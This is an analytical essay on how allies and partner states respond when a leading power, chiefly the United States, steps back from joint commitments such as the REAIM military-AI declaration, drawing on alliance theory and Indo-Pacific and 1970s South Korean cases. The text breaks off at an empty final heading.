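# How partner states respond when a leading power withdraws from joint safety commitments

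## What stepping back means and what partners can do

A joint safety commitment is a promise by several states to reduce a common danger, such as nuclear weapons, climate change or the use of artificial intelligence in war. States may make it by treaty, by declaration or by setting up a shared institution. Such commitments often depend heavily on the leading power, the state whose participation matters most because it owns the most weapons, emits the most carbon or builds the best technology. In AI, that state is the United States. The leading power's partner states are the others that share the commitment, whether or not they are also its treaty allies. Many are middle powers, which have significant influence in world affairs but cannot match the great powers alone. When the leading power steps back, its partners are still part of the commitment and have to decide how much value it still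 has.

Military AI is a small, recent example. The United States endorsed the closing documents of the first two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, but declined to endorse the one from the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. That document has no legal force, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States therefore broke no obligation by declining. Yet Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom, all of which the United States has promised to defend, endorsed the document, according to the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Their governments had to judge whether the United States was rejecting only this document or pulling back more widely.

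That promise of defence is a security guarantee, in which one state undertakes to defend another against attack. A guarantee protects a particular partner, whereas a joint safety commitment lowers a danger to everybody, including the leading power. The best-known guarantee is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO's members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Even Article 5 leaves the protector some discretion, since each member must take only "such action as it deems necessary" (quoted in Rubin 2026, *High, Dry and Allied*). No state can fully know the intentions of even its closest allies, so partners have to estimate how likely the leading power is to do what they need. That estimate is the leading power's perceived reliability. Scholars have studied shaky guarantees for far longer than broken AI commitments, and most of the vocabulary comes from that research.

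### How a leading power steps back

Formal exit is the easiest form of withdrawal to see because a government gives notice on a recorded date. The United States announced its exit from the UN climate framework this way in January 2026. How much partners learn from such a notice depends on what they already believed. Germany's environment minister, Carsten Schneider, called the exit expected but disappointing, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*, which suggests that Germany had lowered its opinion of American climate policy well before the announcement. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether exit has any effect of its own. Using a dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt finds the damage among the treaty's other members, the states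 with a grievance, which go on to ratify fewer agreements with the state that left.

A refusal to sign or renew is harder to interpret because it breaks no promise. The government may dislike the wording, the forum, the other signatories or the whole idea of limits, and it rarely has to explain which. Its partners therefore interpret the refusal using whatever else they know about the relationship. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters that several attendees and delegates at A Coruña thought uncertainty about the future of transatlantic ties had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

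In non-performance, a state remains a signatory but fails to do what it agreed to do. Rubin gives the example of Armenia, which fought Azerbaijan in 2020 without military help from Russia or the other members of their defence pact, the Collective Security Treaty Organization. Moscow's position was that the pact covered Armenia's own territory but not Nagorno-Karabakh, where the fighting took place. Partners learn more from an episode like this than from any speech, but they learn it when they need help, and often amid a dispute over whether any was owed. The same failure is less visible in a safety commitment, where a state may not pay its dues or submit a report.

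A threat to leave does not change the leading power's formal obligations. Donald Trump has suggested that the United States might not defend NATO members that miss their spending targets. Strictly, this is a threat not to fulfill the commitment, since the treaty would stay in force. Partners can infer from such a threat that the leading power considers the commitment negotiable and, usually, what it wants in exchange, but they have to guess whether it would follow through.

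### Abandonment and entrapment

Threats of this sort work because allies fear both abandonment and entrapment. Snyder (1984) analysed these fears in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, using terms he credited to Michael Mandelbaum. An ally that fears abandonment expects to face a crisis alone, while one that fears entrapment expects its partner to drag it into a war over interests it does not share. Snyder used "abandonment" only for reneging on a specific obligation, not for changing sides or drifting out of an alliance. Rubin widens the term to include desertion in peacetime, so that it also covers formal exit.

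Reducing the risk of abandonment raises the risk of entrapment, and the reverse is also true. A state that worries about abandonment can back its ally more firmly and take up the ally's quarrels, so that the ally has every reason to stay. But an ally that is sure of support can act recklessly, and a firm commitment to one partner tends to close off others. If the state instead worries about entrapment and keeps its distance, its ally doubts it and has a reason to look for a more dependable friend. Snyder's historical example is Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before 1914. Grey could see that the steady tightening of the Entente was provoking Germany, but he did little about it because he feared that Russia and France would abandon Britain if he tried.

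The dilemma is more severe when allies can leave. Snyder thought it was harsher in a world of several great powers, where allies could realistically change partners, than in the Cold War, when security interests tied Western Europe to the United States whatever it felt about American policy. He thought conflict within NATO persisted in large part because the dilemma was weak, so members could quarrel with little risk of losing their allies. He also observed that a state has more bargaining power over its ally when its own commitment is weak and ambiguous, which is why a state might threaten to leave.

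Two of America's Asian allies faced the dilemma in 2026, when Washington wanted help in its war with Iran. According to the University of Maryland's *Indo-Pacific Allies Are Hedging, Not Balancing*, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, appeared to agree to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz and joined a carefully worded statement, but in effect declined. South Korea resisted more slowly and more publicly, which kept it out of the war but increased the risk of losing American support. In August Trump substantially reduced joint military exercises with South Korea and tied the decision to its refusal.

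Snyder's trade-off, however, describes an ally's choices and not the combined size of the two dangers. A leading power that demands help in a distant war while threatening to withdraw protection raises fears of entrapment and abandonment at once, which is roughly the position South Korea was in. Entrapment is also less well documented. According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have identified no case in which the United States fought for an ally that its own guarantee had emboldened to behave aggressively, although concern for its reputation and its allies' interests contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. That finding concerns weak allies drawing a strong one into war, whereas over Iran the strong ally sought help from weaker ones.

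### Four responses

A partner that doubts the leading power can respond in four broad ways. Hedging means keeping several, partly contradictory, options open to guard against an uncertain future. Augmentation means building up its own capacity so that it depends less on the leading power. Accommodation means adjusting its policy to what the leading power wants in order to keep its favour. Continuation means working together with the other remaining parties to keep the commitment in force after the leading power withdraws.

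These responses do not map neatly onto the older distinction in international relations between balancing and bandwagoning. As Kuik (2024) summarises the terms in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, a state balances when it rejects a rising power by arming and finding allies against it, and bandwagons when it accepts that power and joins it. Augmentation also involves arming, but without hostility towards the leading power, since the partner's only concern is that the leading power may not come to its aid. Accommodation resembles bandwagoning, except that the power is a long-standing protector rather than a rising one. Continuation has no counterpart in the pair because it is a stance towards a commitment rather than towards a power.

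Scholars argue most about hedging. The Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik defines it, in *Getting hedging right* (2021), as insurance-seeking behaviour under high uncertainty and high stakes. He gives it three attributes:

- the state avoids taking sides between competing powers;
- it pursues opposite measures, so that each offsets the risks of the other;
- it diversifies, in order to have a fallback position.

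Hedging requires all three. Kuik and Rozman point out in *Light or Heavy Hedging* (2020), their introduction to a set of country studies, that non-alignment also means not taking sides but lacks the counteracting measures, so it isn't hedging. There are two sets of these measures, and a hedging state adopts both. It trades with a big power, draws it into regional institutions and defers to it on selected issues to profit while relations are good. It also diversifies its trade, encourages the influence of other powers and improves its armed forces without naming an enemy to protect itself in case relations sour.

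By this standard a treaty ally of the United States can hardly hedge, because it took a side when it signed. The University of Maryland analysis therefore describes a separate pattern, allied hedging, in which a country is unsure about its protector rather than its adversary. Japan, Australia, South Korea and the Philippines are fairly sure that China threatens them but unsure what Washington will do about it, so they stay in the alliance and prepare for the possibility that it fails. Thailand, also an American ally, does not fit the pattern. Its government feels less threatened by China, so it worries less about American reliability and hedges between the two powers in the ordinary way.

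The obvious objection is that this use of "hedging" is too broad. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, warn that if any combination of engagement and protective measures qualifies, hedging becomes ubiquitous and the term loses its analytical value. Even a state in open military resistance to a foreign power would count if it kept trading with that power. Some recent definitions are broad. Habtom (2025), in *European Hedging as a Diplomatic Opportunity for the United States*, applies the word to European countries that reduce their dependence on Washington and cultivate other major powers. A conference paper on Brazil and Mexico, *The Logics and Limits of Hedging in Foreign Policy* (2026), defines hedging as a strategy to reduce the risks of perceived overdependence on a stronger power. Under that definition, augmentation is also hedging, so it makes no sense to ask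 which of the two a partner chose.

*Reassessing hedging*, by Lim and Cooper, goes to the other extreme, excluding activities that force no trade-off and counting only signals that leave the extent of a state's shared security interests with the great powers ambiguous. This definition is much clearer, but it would exclude much of what allies do. Japan's sale of warships worth more than $6.5 billion to Australia, for example, gives both countries something to fall back on if Washington fails them, but it hardly obscures which side either is on. A reasonable middle course keeps Lim and Cooper's requirement of a real trade-off and Kuik's requirement of measures that pull in different directions, but drops the requirement that the state be neutral.

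*Theorizing Hedging* (Kuik, 2026) describes hedging as the most common behaviour of non-great powers under uncertainty. If this is right, finding that a partner hedges after an American withdrawal proves very little, because it was probably hedging before. Evidence of a response has to show a change after the withdrawal, either a new option or more money for an existing one.

### What counts as evidence

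Motives are hard to observe, so a test of the four responses has to rely on actions. The table lists actions that support each reading and facts that would undercut it. Its AI examples refer to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

| Response | Acts that count as evidence | Facts that undercut the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | The partner keeps cooperating with the leading power and, at some cost, opens an alternative: security or technology pacts with third states, renewed contact with the leader's rival, partial or ambiguous refusals of the leader's requests | The partner did the same before the leader stepped back, or the alternative costs it nothing |
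| Augmentation | The partner pays for its own version of what the leader supplies: forces that can operate alone, domestic arms production, its own intelligence; in AI, its own computing capacity and its own means of testing frontier models | The new capacity still needs the leader's parts, data or permission |
| Accommodation | The partner meets a demand, drops a policy that the leader dislikes, or leaves a joint text unsigned after the leader has done so | The partner wanted the change anyway |
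| Continuation | The remaining parties sign, ratify, pay, hold the next meeting and go on complying | Signatures arrive, but no money, meetings or compliance follow |

Real responses rarely fit a single category. Japan's promise of $550 billion in financing for American investments by 2029, in return for lower tariffs, looks like accommodation, but according to the University of Maryland analysis, Tokyo has also steered the announced projects towards energy and critical minerals, which Japan needs for its own economic security. Continuation can be just as hard to identify early on. RSIS's commentators argue that the Netherlands and South Korea, the middle powers that started the military AI summits, could sustain them without either superpower, but the A Coruña meeting ended with no sign of whether there would be a fourth summit.

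Defence spending is the act most likely to mislead, because it fits three of the responses equally well. Australia plans to invest $425 billion over ten years in modernising its armed forces. Washington has been pressing its allies to carry more of the burden, so the plan can look like accommodation. It can also look like augmentation, since a stated aim in Australia's own strategy documents is "greater self-reliance over the longer-term". And the University of Maryland analysis, which reports both of these facts, lists stronger independent capabilities among the marks of allied hedging. The budget total cannot show which response is under way, but what the money buys can help. Submarines that depend on American technology tie Canberra closer to Washington, while munitions that Australia can make and fire by itself reduce its dependence. The timing helps too, since a rise that follows an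 American demand suggests a different motive from one that follows an American withdrawal. So does the rest of the government's policy, because spending counts towards hedging only if other measures point in another direction. Even then, China's military pressure might explain the whole increase, and no list of signs can rule that out.

Analysts disagree about which response to expect. Some expect doubt about the leading power to produce hedging, and others expect withdrawal to drive partners to build their own strength. Some think dependent partners will give the leading power what it asks because they cannot do without it, while others are more hopeful that the remaining parties will keep the commitment going. Much of the disagreement is about whether perceived reliability affects governments' choices at all, or whether they respond mainly to nearby threats and domestic politics. Kuik concludes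 that structural conditions largely explain when states start or stop hedging, while domestic factors explain the form it takes. It also matters whether a partner can replace what the leading power takes away, either by its own efforts or from another supplier. Nearly all the theory concerns promises to fight for an ally, which may be a poor guide to promises about AI, because a state that loses its protector is exposed at once, while one that loses a co-signatory to an AI declaration may notice no difference for years.

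## The view that doubt about the leader produces hedging

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, stated this view at Davos in January 2026. He argued that hegemons cannot keep making money out of their relationships, because "Allies will diversify to hedge against uncertainty" and buy insurance (World Economic Forum, 2026). A partner can hedge simply because it has become less sure of the leading power, without disliking it or expecting it to leave. The partner's policy can therefore change long before any treaty ends, and a tariff or a social media post may matter as much as a formal exit.

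### The insurance argument

On this view, the leading power does something that makes its partners less confident of its help in a crisis. They then expect a crisis to harm them more, and at some point they decide that precautions they had considered too burdensome are worth taking.

The less likely a reliable leader would be to send a signal, the more that signal should make a partner doubt the leader. In a paper for a Singapore workshop, Brian Blankenship of the University of Miami points out that the United States quarrelled with its allies over trade and defence spending throughout the Cold War (recorded in Xu and Chow's *CAG Workshop on "Rethinking Alliance Politics in Asia"*, 2026). An ally therefore learns little from one more demand for money, but more from an unannounced change to a shared military plan. Signals can also come from outside defence. Perry World House's *Changes to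 U.S. Foreign Policy and Responses by the Indo-Pacific Actors* (2026) reports that a March 2026 workshop concluded that American tariffs had undermined the Indo-Pacific's confidence in the United States.

Partners also distinguish between the leader's will to help and its means, and doubt about either makes effective help seem less likely. At the Singapore workshop, Kei Koga of Nanyang Technological University said that Japan had generally trusted America's commitment under Presidents Obama and Biden but worried that its military edge was shrinking. Under Trump, Japan came to doubt the commitment as well.

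An invented example shows when insurance pays. Suppose a partner faces a 10% chance of a crisis, and being abandoned in that crisis would cost it 100. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the leader would help, its expected loss is 10% of 10% of 100, which is 1. A hedge that halves the loss saves 0.5. The hedge costs 2, so the partner should not buy it. If its confidence in the leader falls to 50%, the expected loss rises to 5, the hedge saves 2.5, and the partner should buy. In general, a hedge pays when

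*p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of a crisis, *r* the chance that the leader helps, *L* the cost of abandonment, *h* the share of that cost which the hedge removes, and *c* its price.

| Chance of a crisis | Chance that the leader helps | Expected loss without the hedge | Saving from the hedge | Worth a price of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 10% | 60% | 4 | 2 | Breaks even |
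| 10% | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 50% | 90% | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |

In this example, an ally hedges only once its confidence in the leader drops below 60%, so it could lose a good deal of faith without visibly reacting. The threshold rises with the loss the ally expects if it is abandoned. Blankenship quotes Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, who joked that 5% credibility was enough to deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took 95%. An ally would have a threshold of 95% if it expected to lose 800 rather than 100 from abandonment, which is a plausible belief for a country that fears nuclear attack.

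In the same example, a doubtful ally would still stay in the alliance, because at 50% confidence the leader's promise halves the expected loss from 10 to 5. A hedge that leaves the promise intact lowers the total to 4.5, including what the ally spends on the hedge. If the hedge led the leader to withdraw its promise, the total would be 7, which is worse than the 5 the ally would face without hedging. The ally therefore has good reason to choose a hedge that the leader will tolerate.

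The bottom row of the table shows why the argument is hard to test. A partner that still has 90% confidence in the leader, but now sees a 50% chance of a crisis, buys exactly the same hedge as one that has lost faith in the leader. An observer who sees only the purchase cannot tell whether the partner's confidence or its estimate of the crisis risk has changed.

### Allied hedging in the Indo-Pacific

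In the University of Maryland paper of August 2026, Lucas Myers developed the idea of allied hedging, in which allies hedge because they doubt their protector. The Chinese threat alone would lead Japan, Australia, South Korea and the Philippines to balance alongside the United States, and Myers thinks they were doing this during Trump's first term. Doubt about Washington then pushed them partway towards traditional hedging, though not to a middle position between the great powers. They draw closer to Washington, add other partners, refuse some American requests and keep up contacts with Beijing, in proportions that vary by country.

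Myers gives several reasons why the allies remain in the alliance. They lack the forces, industry and nuclear weapons to balance China alone, decades of cooperation have tied their institutions to America's, and the United States is still reliable enough to be worth keeping as an ally. For example, it publicly backed the Philippines during recent clashes in the South China Sea. Other writers attribute allied hedging to the allies' economic dependence on China and uncertainty about Chinese intentions. Myers disagrees, because Chinese pressure has left these governments in little doubt about what China wants.

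**Japan** is the closest of the four to plain balancing. It has deepened its defence ties with Australia, the Philippines and South Korea, but has reached out to Beijing only slightly, mainly through trade talks that also included Seoul. Tokyo cited its constitution as the reason it could not help in the Strait of Hormuz. Yet Japan had sent troops to Iraq in non-combat roles after the 2003 invasion and ships to fight piracy off Somalia, so it could have offered something if it had wanted to.

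Koga told the Singapore workshop that uncertainty about American commitment has led security planners in Tokyo to start seriously considering alternatives to the American alliance. Their Plan B is to supplement the alliance with a network of like-minded countries that share intelligence and technology and coordinate on defence. Plan C is a "soft landing" with China through limited concessions. Koga stressed that Plan C is theoretical and that Japan might consider it only if the United States withdrew on a large scale.

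**Australia** has signed mutual defence treaties with Fiji and Papua New Guinea and is reportedly helping Japan to build a central intelligence agency. Its prime minister, like South Korea's president, has made a state visit to Beijing. When Washington wanted help against Iran, Australia sent missile defences to the Persian Gulf but presented the deployment as a response to a request from the United Arab Emirates. Its largest defence project, the plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS pact with the United States and Britain, fits the theory less well because it ties Australia more closely to the United States. Iain Henry of the Australian National University argued in Singapore that AUKUS may have reduced Australia's room for manoeuvre by concentrating too much on one partnership.

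The Philippines is the most exposed. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. has expanded joint exercises with American forces and given them access to more sites. But he has also signalled openness to exploring for oil and gas with China, and in August 2026 he publicly assured Beijing that American forces would not launch strikes from Philippine soil. Miguel Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy says Manila is discussing aircraft from South Korea and submarines from France, and he sees a growing recognition there that it cannot rely absolutely on American promises. The Trump administration has given Manila some reason for doubt. It called the Philippines a "model ally" but announced a 12.5% tariff on Philippine goods, compared with 10% on Cambodia's, the week Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited.

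Of the four allies, South Korea comes closest to traditional hedging. President Lee Jae Myung's liberal government wants warmer relations with China, partly because of its influence over North Korea. Even so, Lee has said in Washington that his country can no longer depend on the United States for security while depending on China for its economy. All four have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to reduce reliance on Chinese supply chains.

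Thailand, the contrasting case, has come to see China as less dangerous over the past two decades, and the formula shows why doubts about Washington would then matter little. If the chance of a crisis is only 1%, a fall in confidence from 90% to 50% raises the expected benefit of the hedge from 0.05 to 0.25, far too little to justify the hedge. However, Thailand is only one case, and its hedging began long before Trump took office. It shows that a state facing a weak threat can be indifferent to American reliability, but not that doubt made the other four act.

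### What happened to South Korea

On Sunday 16 August 2026, the day before the annual Ulchi Freedom Shield exercise began, Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to "substantially reduce" American drills with South Korea. The exercise would now end on 21 August instead of 27 August, as Bahk (2026) reported in *S. Korea, US shorten UFS exercise, scale back field drills*, and its second phase, a simulated counteroffensive, looked likely to be cancelled. The two militaries also agreed to shrink or postpone some of the 14 largest field exercises. South Korea's defence minister still expected 159 field exercises over the year, so the military loss was modest. The way Trump made the decision was more worrying for Seoul. Its foreign minister told lawmakers that neither his government nor American officials had known what Trump would post.

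Myers treats the cut as punishment for Seoul's resistance to American demands. South Korea promised in 2025 to invest $350 billion in the United States but had announced no specific projects, and in January 2026 Trump threatened it with tariffs over the delay. South Korea then declined to help against Iran. Trump mentioned that refusal in his announcement but called his decision "somewhat unrelated" to it, according to CBS News' *Trump orders scale-back of military exercises with South Korea*. His other reasons were the cost of the drills and his good relationship with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. He had also halted the exercises in 2018 after meeting Kim in Singapore, when no request over Iran was at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders Pentagon to scale back joint exercises with South Korea* (2026) reports that as recently as May his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had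 held South Korea up as an example to other allies.

The cut may therefore have been only partly a penalty. Japan also refused to send forces to Hormuz but kept its exercises. Myers credits Prime Minister Takaichi's tact for this. A simpler possibility is that Trump wanted to please Kim, and cutting drills with Japan would not have done that.

Whatever Trump's motive, other allies now have to allow for retaliation, which could make them hedge less or more. In the example above, an expected penalty of 1 raises the burden of hedging from 2 to 3, so an ally with 50% confidence no longer hedges. But if the punishment also cuts the ally's confidence to 30%, hedging saves 3.5, more than the burden of 3, and the ally hedges again. Myers expects the loss of confidence to outweigh the fear of punishment and advises Washington not to treat every refusal as disloyalty.

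South Korea's conduct since August is an early test of that prediction. Lee first responded by praising the alliance and arguing that a stronger South Korea would be a more valuable ally, according to WYSO's *S. Korea stresses US alliance amid confusion over Trump drill cut* (2026). He also renewed his call for Seoul to take wartime command of its own forces, which an American general would now lead. That would be a substantial hedge, but Lee had wanted it before the drills were cut. Washington also has a say in the timing. The Korea Times' *Korea seeks 'top-down' approach with US for breakthrough in OPCON transfer* (2026) reported in October that Seoul was aiming for a date before 2030 and that the Americans were wary of a rushed handover. By then the two governments had postponed their annual defence meeting to the following year, for the first time since 1998.

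In November, Seoul moved towards Washington's position on Iran. Lee's cabinet approved a plan to send an anti-piracy unit, built around one destroyer, from the Gulf of Aden to waters south of Oman, with a patrol aircraft and mine-clearing equipment. The new area ends about 650 kilometres short of the Strait of Hormuz. A Foreign Ministry official acknowledged that the plan was probably connected to American requests (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Decision to expand naval unit's operations toward Hormuz Strait*). The Defence Ministry instead cited a rise in reported piracy, from 11 incidents in 2025 to 36 so far in 2026 (The Korea Times, *Seoul to send anti-piracy unit closer to Hormuz, add mine-clearing team*, 2026). Late in the month, the National Assembly's defence committee backed the plan, while Lee repeated that the unit would stay out of the war and the strait (The Korea Times, *President reaffirms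 Cheonghae unit will widen role, but stay out of war*, 2026).

Seoul's answer resembles the hedging Myers describes, because it is a partial yes that leaves Seoul uncommitted on the main question. But it is harder to explain as insurance. Within three months of an apparent punishment, South Korea had given Washington part of what it wanted and had gained no new protection against abandonment, which looks at least as much like accommodation as hedging.

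### Hedging or balancing?

A theory that counts closer ties, new partners, refusals and outreach all as hedging is difficult to contradict, because an ally fits it both when it agrees with Washington and when it declines. Two findings would count against the theory: that allies lost confidence in the United States but added no alternatives that required sacrifice, or that they added new options in response to Chinese pressure, regardless of what Washington did. By this test, the four kinds of behaviour are not equally good evidence of hedging.

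New partnerships among America's allies are weak evidence of hedging because most of the network predates the doubt about the United States. The United States Studies Centre's *Alliances* reports that security cooperation among the allies grew for two decades alongside their integration with the United States. Myers dates much of that growth to years when, in Myers's reading, the allies were balancing. President Biden hosted the high point of the rapprochement between Japan and South Korea, the Camp David summit of August 2023, though the think tank Beyond the Horizon describes that rapprochement as a critical hedge against American unpredictability. Koga makes a similar objection about the Philippines. Chinese encroachment in the South China Sea, including the 2012 confrontation at Scarborough Shoal, led Manila to try several diplomatic, legal and military responses at once, so its new partnerships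 may be a response to China and have little to do with any failing of the alliance.

Refusals fit the insurance argument even less well, because refusing the leader's request does not protect an ally from abandonment and probably makes abandonment more likely. Fear of entrapment better explains the refusals over Iran. South Korea's refusals have a long history. During the Vietnam War, its leaders negotiated limits on their troops' role, as Jiyoung Ko of Korea University noted at the Singapore workshop. Doubt could still contribute indirectly. In the example, the leader's promise is worth 9 to an ally with 90% confidence in it and only 5 to one with 50%, so the doubtful ally has less to lose by giving offence. Doubt could plausibly have made Tokyo or Canberra more willing to refuse than they once were, but it isn't needed to explain either government's conduct over Iran.

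The main rival explanation is that these allies are balancing China. Pacheco Pardo, Jo and colleagues reach that conclusion about Japan and South Korea in *Beyond Hedging?*, using government white papers and 226 speeches that the two countries' leaders gave abroad between 2013 and 2022. In their scheme, a hedging government perceives uncertainty, wants room for manoeuvre and improvises, while a balancing government perceives a definite threat, wants control over the outcome and follows a plan. By these criteria, Japan balanced throughout the period. South Korea hedged under President Park Geun-hye, who joined trade talks that included China and stayed out of the American-led ones, and then moved towards balancing under her successor, Moon Jae-in.

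Their study challenges the insurance view because it covers Trump's first term, when he criticised both allies as free-riders, imposed tariffs and pursued an erratic policy towards North Korea. Pacheco Pardo and colleagues find that neither country turned to hedging as a result. Moon stressed the importance of the alliance in 63% of the speeches in which he mentioned Washington, a higher share than Park's. A defender of the insurance view could reply that confidence fell, but not to the threshold for hedging. Speeches are also a poor guide to private doubt, since an ally that fears abandonment has good reason to praise the alliance more. Both replies are reasonable, but anyone who relies on them can no longer treat warm words as evidence of confidence or small shocks as a cause of hedging.

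Balancing is worst at explaining outreach to Beijing. If the Philippines had reacted only to Chinese pressure, it would have had little reason to reassure China while that pressure continued. But Manila also had other reasons for outreach, since it faced a severe energy crisis and, as chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2026, wanted to conclude a code of conduct for the South China Sea. Koga's account of Japan remains the best evidence for the insurance view, because it links a new kind of planning to a specific doubt about American commitment. However, it is one scholar's report of what officials are thinking about, and thinking about a Plan B commits a state to less than any other form of hedging.

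### Whether the alliances are on track

Some analysts see little hedging in the same region. Curtis (2026), in *How the Indo-Pacific is Coping with a Less Reliable United States*, judged in April that the main alliances were still making progress. American and Japanese forces had just held an exercise with 5,000 participants. Trump had endorsed AUKUS in October 2025 after initial scepticism, and Washington planned 500 military engagements with the Philippines in 2026 and $2.5 billion in military financing by 2030. Curtis thinks hedging may happen later, if America stays bogged down elsewhere and its allies begin to accommodate China.

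Curtis and Myers disagree partly because they define "hedging" differently. Curtis uses it only for a softening towards China, which Myers agrees has barely begun, while Myers also counts precautions that allies take within the alliance. Both can therefore be right about Japan, which trains closely with American forces and is thinking about how to manage without them. They differ more on how much strain the alliances are under, and here Curtis's timing and choice of cases matter. Curtis wrote before the August cut and discusses Japan, Australia, the Philippines and India, but not South Korea, where relations have deteriorated most.

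Curtis's reading explains most of the observed behavior of Japan and Australia, since their largest commitments still depend on Washington. Doubt seems to have changed their fallback options more than their actions. This also fits the insurance argument if they expect the trouble to pass, and Myers reports that diplomats in the region hope the Trump administration is an aberration. A government that expects to trust Washington again in a few years should prefer small hedges that it can drop. Myers predicts that if the doubts outlast this administration, some allies will behave more like Thailand and others will put more into coalitions of middle powers. A new American president in 2029 will test this better than anything so far, because Washington's reliability could then change sharply while the threat from China stayed much the same.

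## The view that withdrawal makes partners build their own strength

Advocates of burden sharing think a lasting withdrawal would lead partners to do much more than hedge in small ways. In their view, partners neglect their own defence because the leading power protects them anyway, and they will make up the shortfall once that protection ends.

People hold this view for different reasons. The Trump administration wants European allies to take primary responsibility for the continent's conventional defence, according to The Straits Times' *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada's defence spending*. Advocates of American restraint want the United States to make fewer promises to fight for others. Preble, Grieco and Ashford, in *Fit for Purpose*, suggest smaller or more flexible alliances and borrow Pentagon official Elbridge Colby's phrase "partnerships, not dependencies". They surveyed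 foreign policy experts in 26 countries in 2025, interviewed others, and concluded that Indo-Pacific allies share burdens because they cannot take the American commitment for granted. This is their interpretation rather than a survey result, and these allies also have China to worry about.

### Why protected partners spend too little

The economic argument comes from Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), which treats an alliance's defence as a collective good. If a nuclear arsenal deters attacks on every member, protecting one member does not reduce the protection of the others, and the alliance cannot easily exclude a member that paid nothing. Each government pays the full cost of any defence it adds but counts only the benefit to itself. As a result, the alliance buys too little defence, and its larger members pay more than their proportional share.

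Suppose that two allies, a leader and a partner, each value the alliance's total defence, *G*, at *v* × ln *G*, where *v* measures how much the country cares about defence. The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the last. One more unit costs 1 and is worth *v*/*G*, so a country stops buying when *G* reaches *v*. If *v* is 80 for the leader and 20 for the partner, the leader buys 80 and the partner buys nothing, because the total already exceeds the 20 it would buy alone. The two would do best with a total of 100, where one more unit is worth 1 to them combined. If the leader withdraws and its defence no longer counts towards the total, the partner buys 20.

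| Leader's spending | Partner's spending | Partner's total protection |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |

As the advocates expect, the leader's withdrawal makes the partner spend, but only after a very deep cut. Even then, the partner replaces only part of what it lost and ends up with a quarter of its former protection, so it is no safer, though the result may be fairer to the leader's taxpayers. Withdrawal also doesn't end free-riding when the leader has several partners. If three partners have *v* of 20, 10 and 10, the first buys 20 and the others buy nothing, although 40 would be best for the group.

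Allies spend money on defence even when a strong leader protects them, partly because armed forces also do things that benefit only their own country, such as patrolling its coast. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (1993), a survey of the research that followed Olson and Zeckhauser, calls this explanation the "joint product" model. The more of its defence budget a partner spends on such national purposes, the less it was free-riding before a withdrawal, and the less the withdrawal should change its spending.

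### South Korea in the 1970s

South Korea is the best historical case for this view because the United States removed troops from the country. In January 1968, North Korean commandos attacked the Blue House, the presidential residence in Seoul. Days later the North seized an American ship, the USS Pueblo, and in 1969 it shot down an American spy plane. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) reports that President Nixon prepared to retaliate for the plane but took no military action. Also in 1969, Nixon announced the Nixon Doctrine, which encouraged Asian allies to develop their own defences.

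In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea (Burr, 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*). South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, objected strongly, but the 7th Infantry Division left in 1971. Nixon also opened relations with China that year without consulting Seoul, and Park feared that the great powers would settle Korea's future without him.

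At the time, South Korea depended on American aid even for guns and ammunition. Nixon had promised $1.5 billion to modernise its forces in exchange for the troop cut, but Congress soon undercut the promise because of the cost of the Vietnam War, according to *Mars and Manna* (Kwon, 2018). Park responded with a campaign for "self-reliant national defence". In January 1973 he announced a plan to develop heavy industry, including steel, shipbuilding and machinery. The public version did not mention weapons, but the plan's main purpose was to arm South Korean troops with domestic equipment. A law passed the next month gave private manufacturers cheap loans and tax breaks for military production, exempted their skilled workers from military service and protected their factories from labour disputes. Park added a defence tax in 1975.

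The programme worked, and its effects went well beyond the army. Hyundai won a contract to make tanks in 1974, and Kia's work on armoured vehicles gave it welding skills that Kwon thinks helped launch the country's car and shipbuilding industries. But Park carried out the programme under a constitution that gave him the presidency for life. Strikes were also banned, and most partner states neither could nor should copy that.

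Park also wanted a nuclear weapon. Choi (2014) writes in *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76* that by early 1972 Park had ordered an aide, Oh Won-chol, to secure the technology. In December 1974 Park authorised weapons design under a secret programme called Project 890, with separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. The missile team grew to more than 250 people. The nuclear team had about fifty, and the CIA judged that it made little progress because of infighting and incompetence. Seoul meanwhile negotiated with Canada for reactors and with France for a reprocessing plant, which could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

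American nuclear weapons, about 600 by Choi's account, were still in South Korea throughout this period, but they did not reassure Park once he doubted that the United States would use them. In *The Evolution of U.S. Extended Deterrence and South Korea's Nuclear Ambitions*, Jang (2016) argues that Park's growing uncertainty about the American commitment led him to seek nuclear weapons of his own.

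### How Washington stopped the bomb

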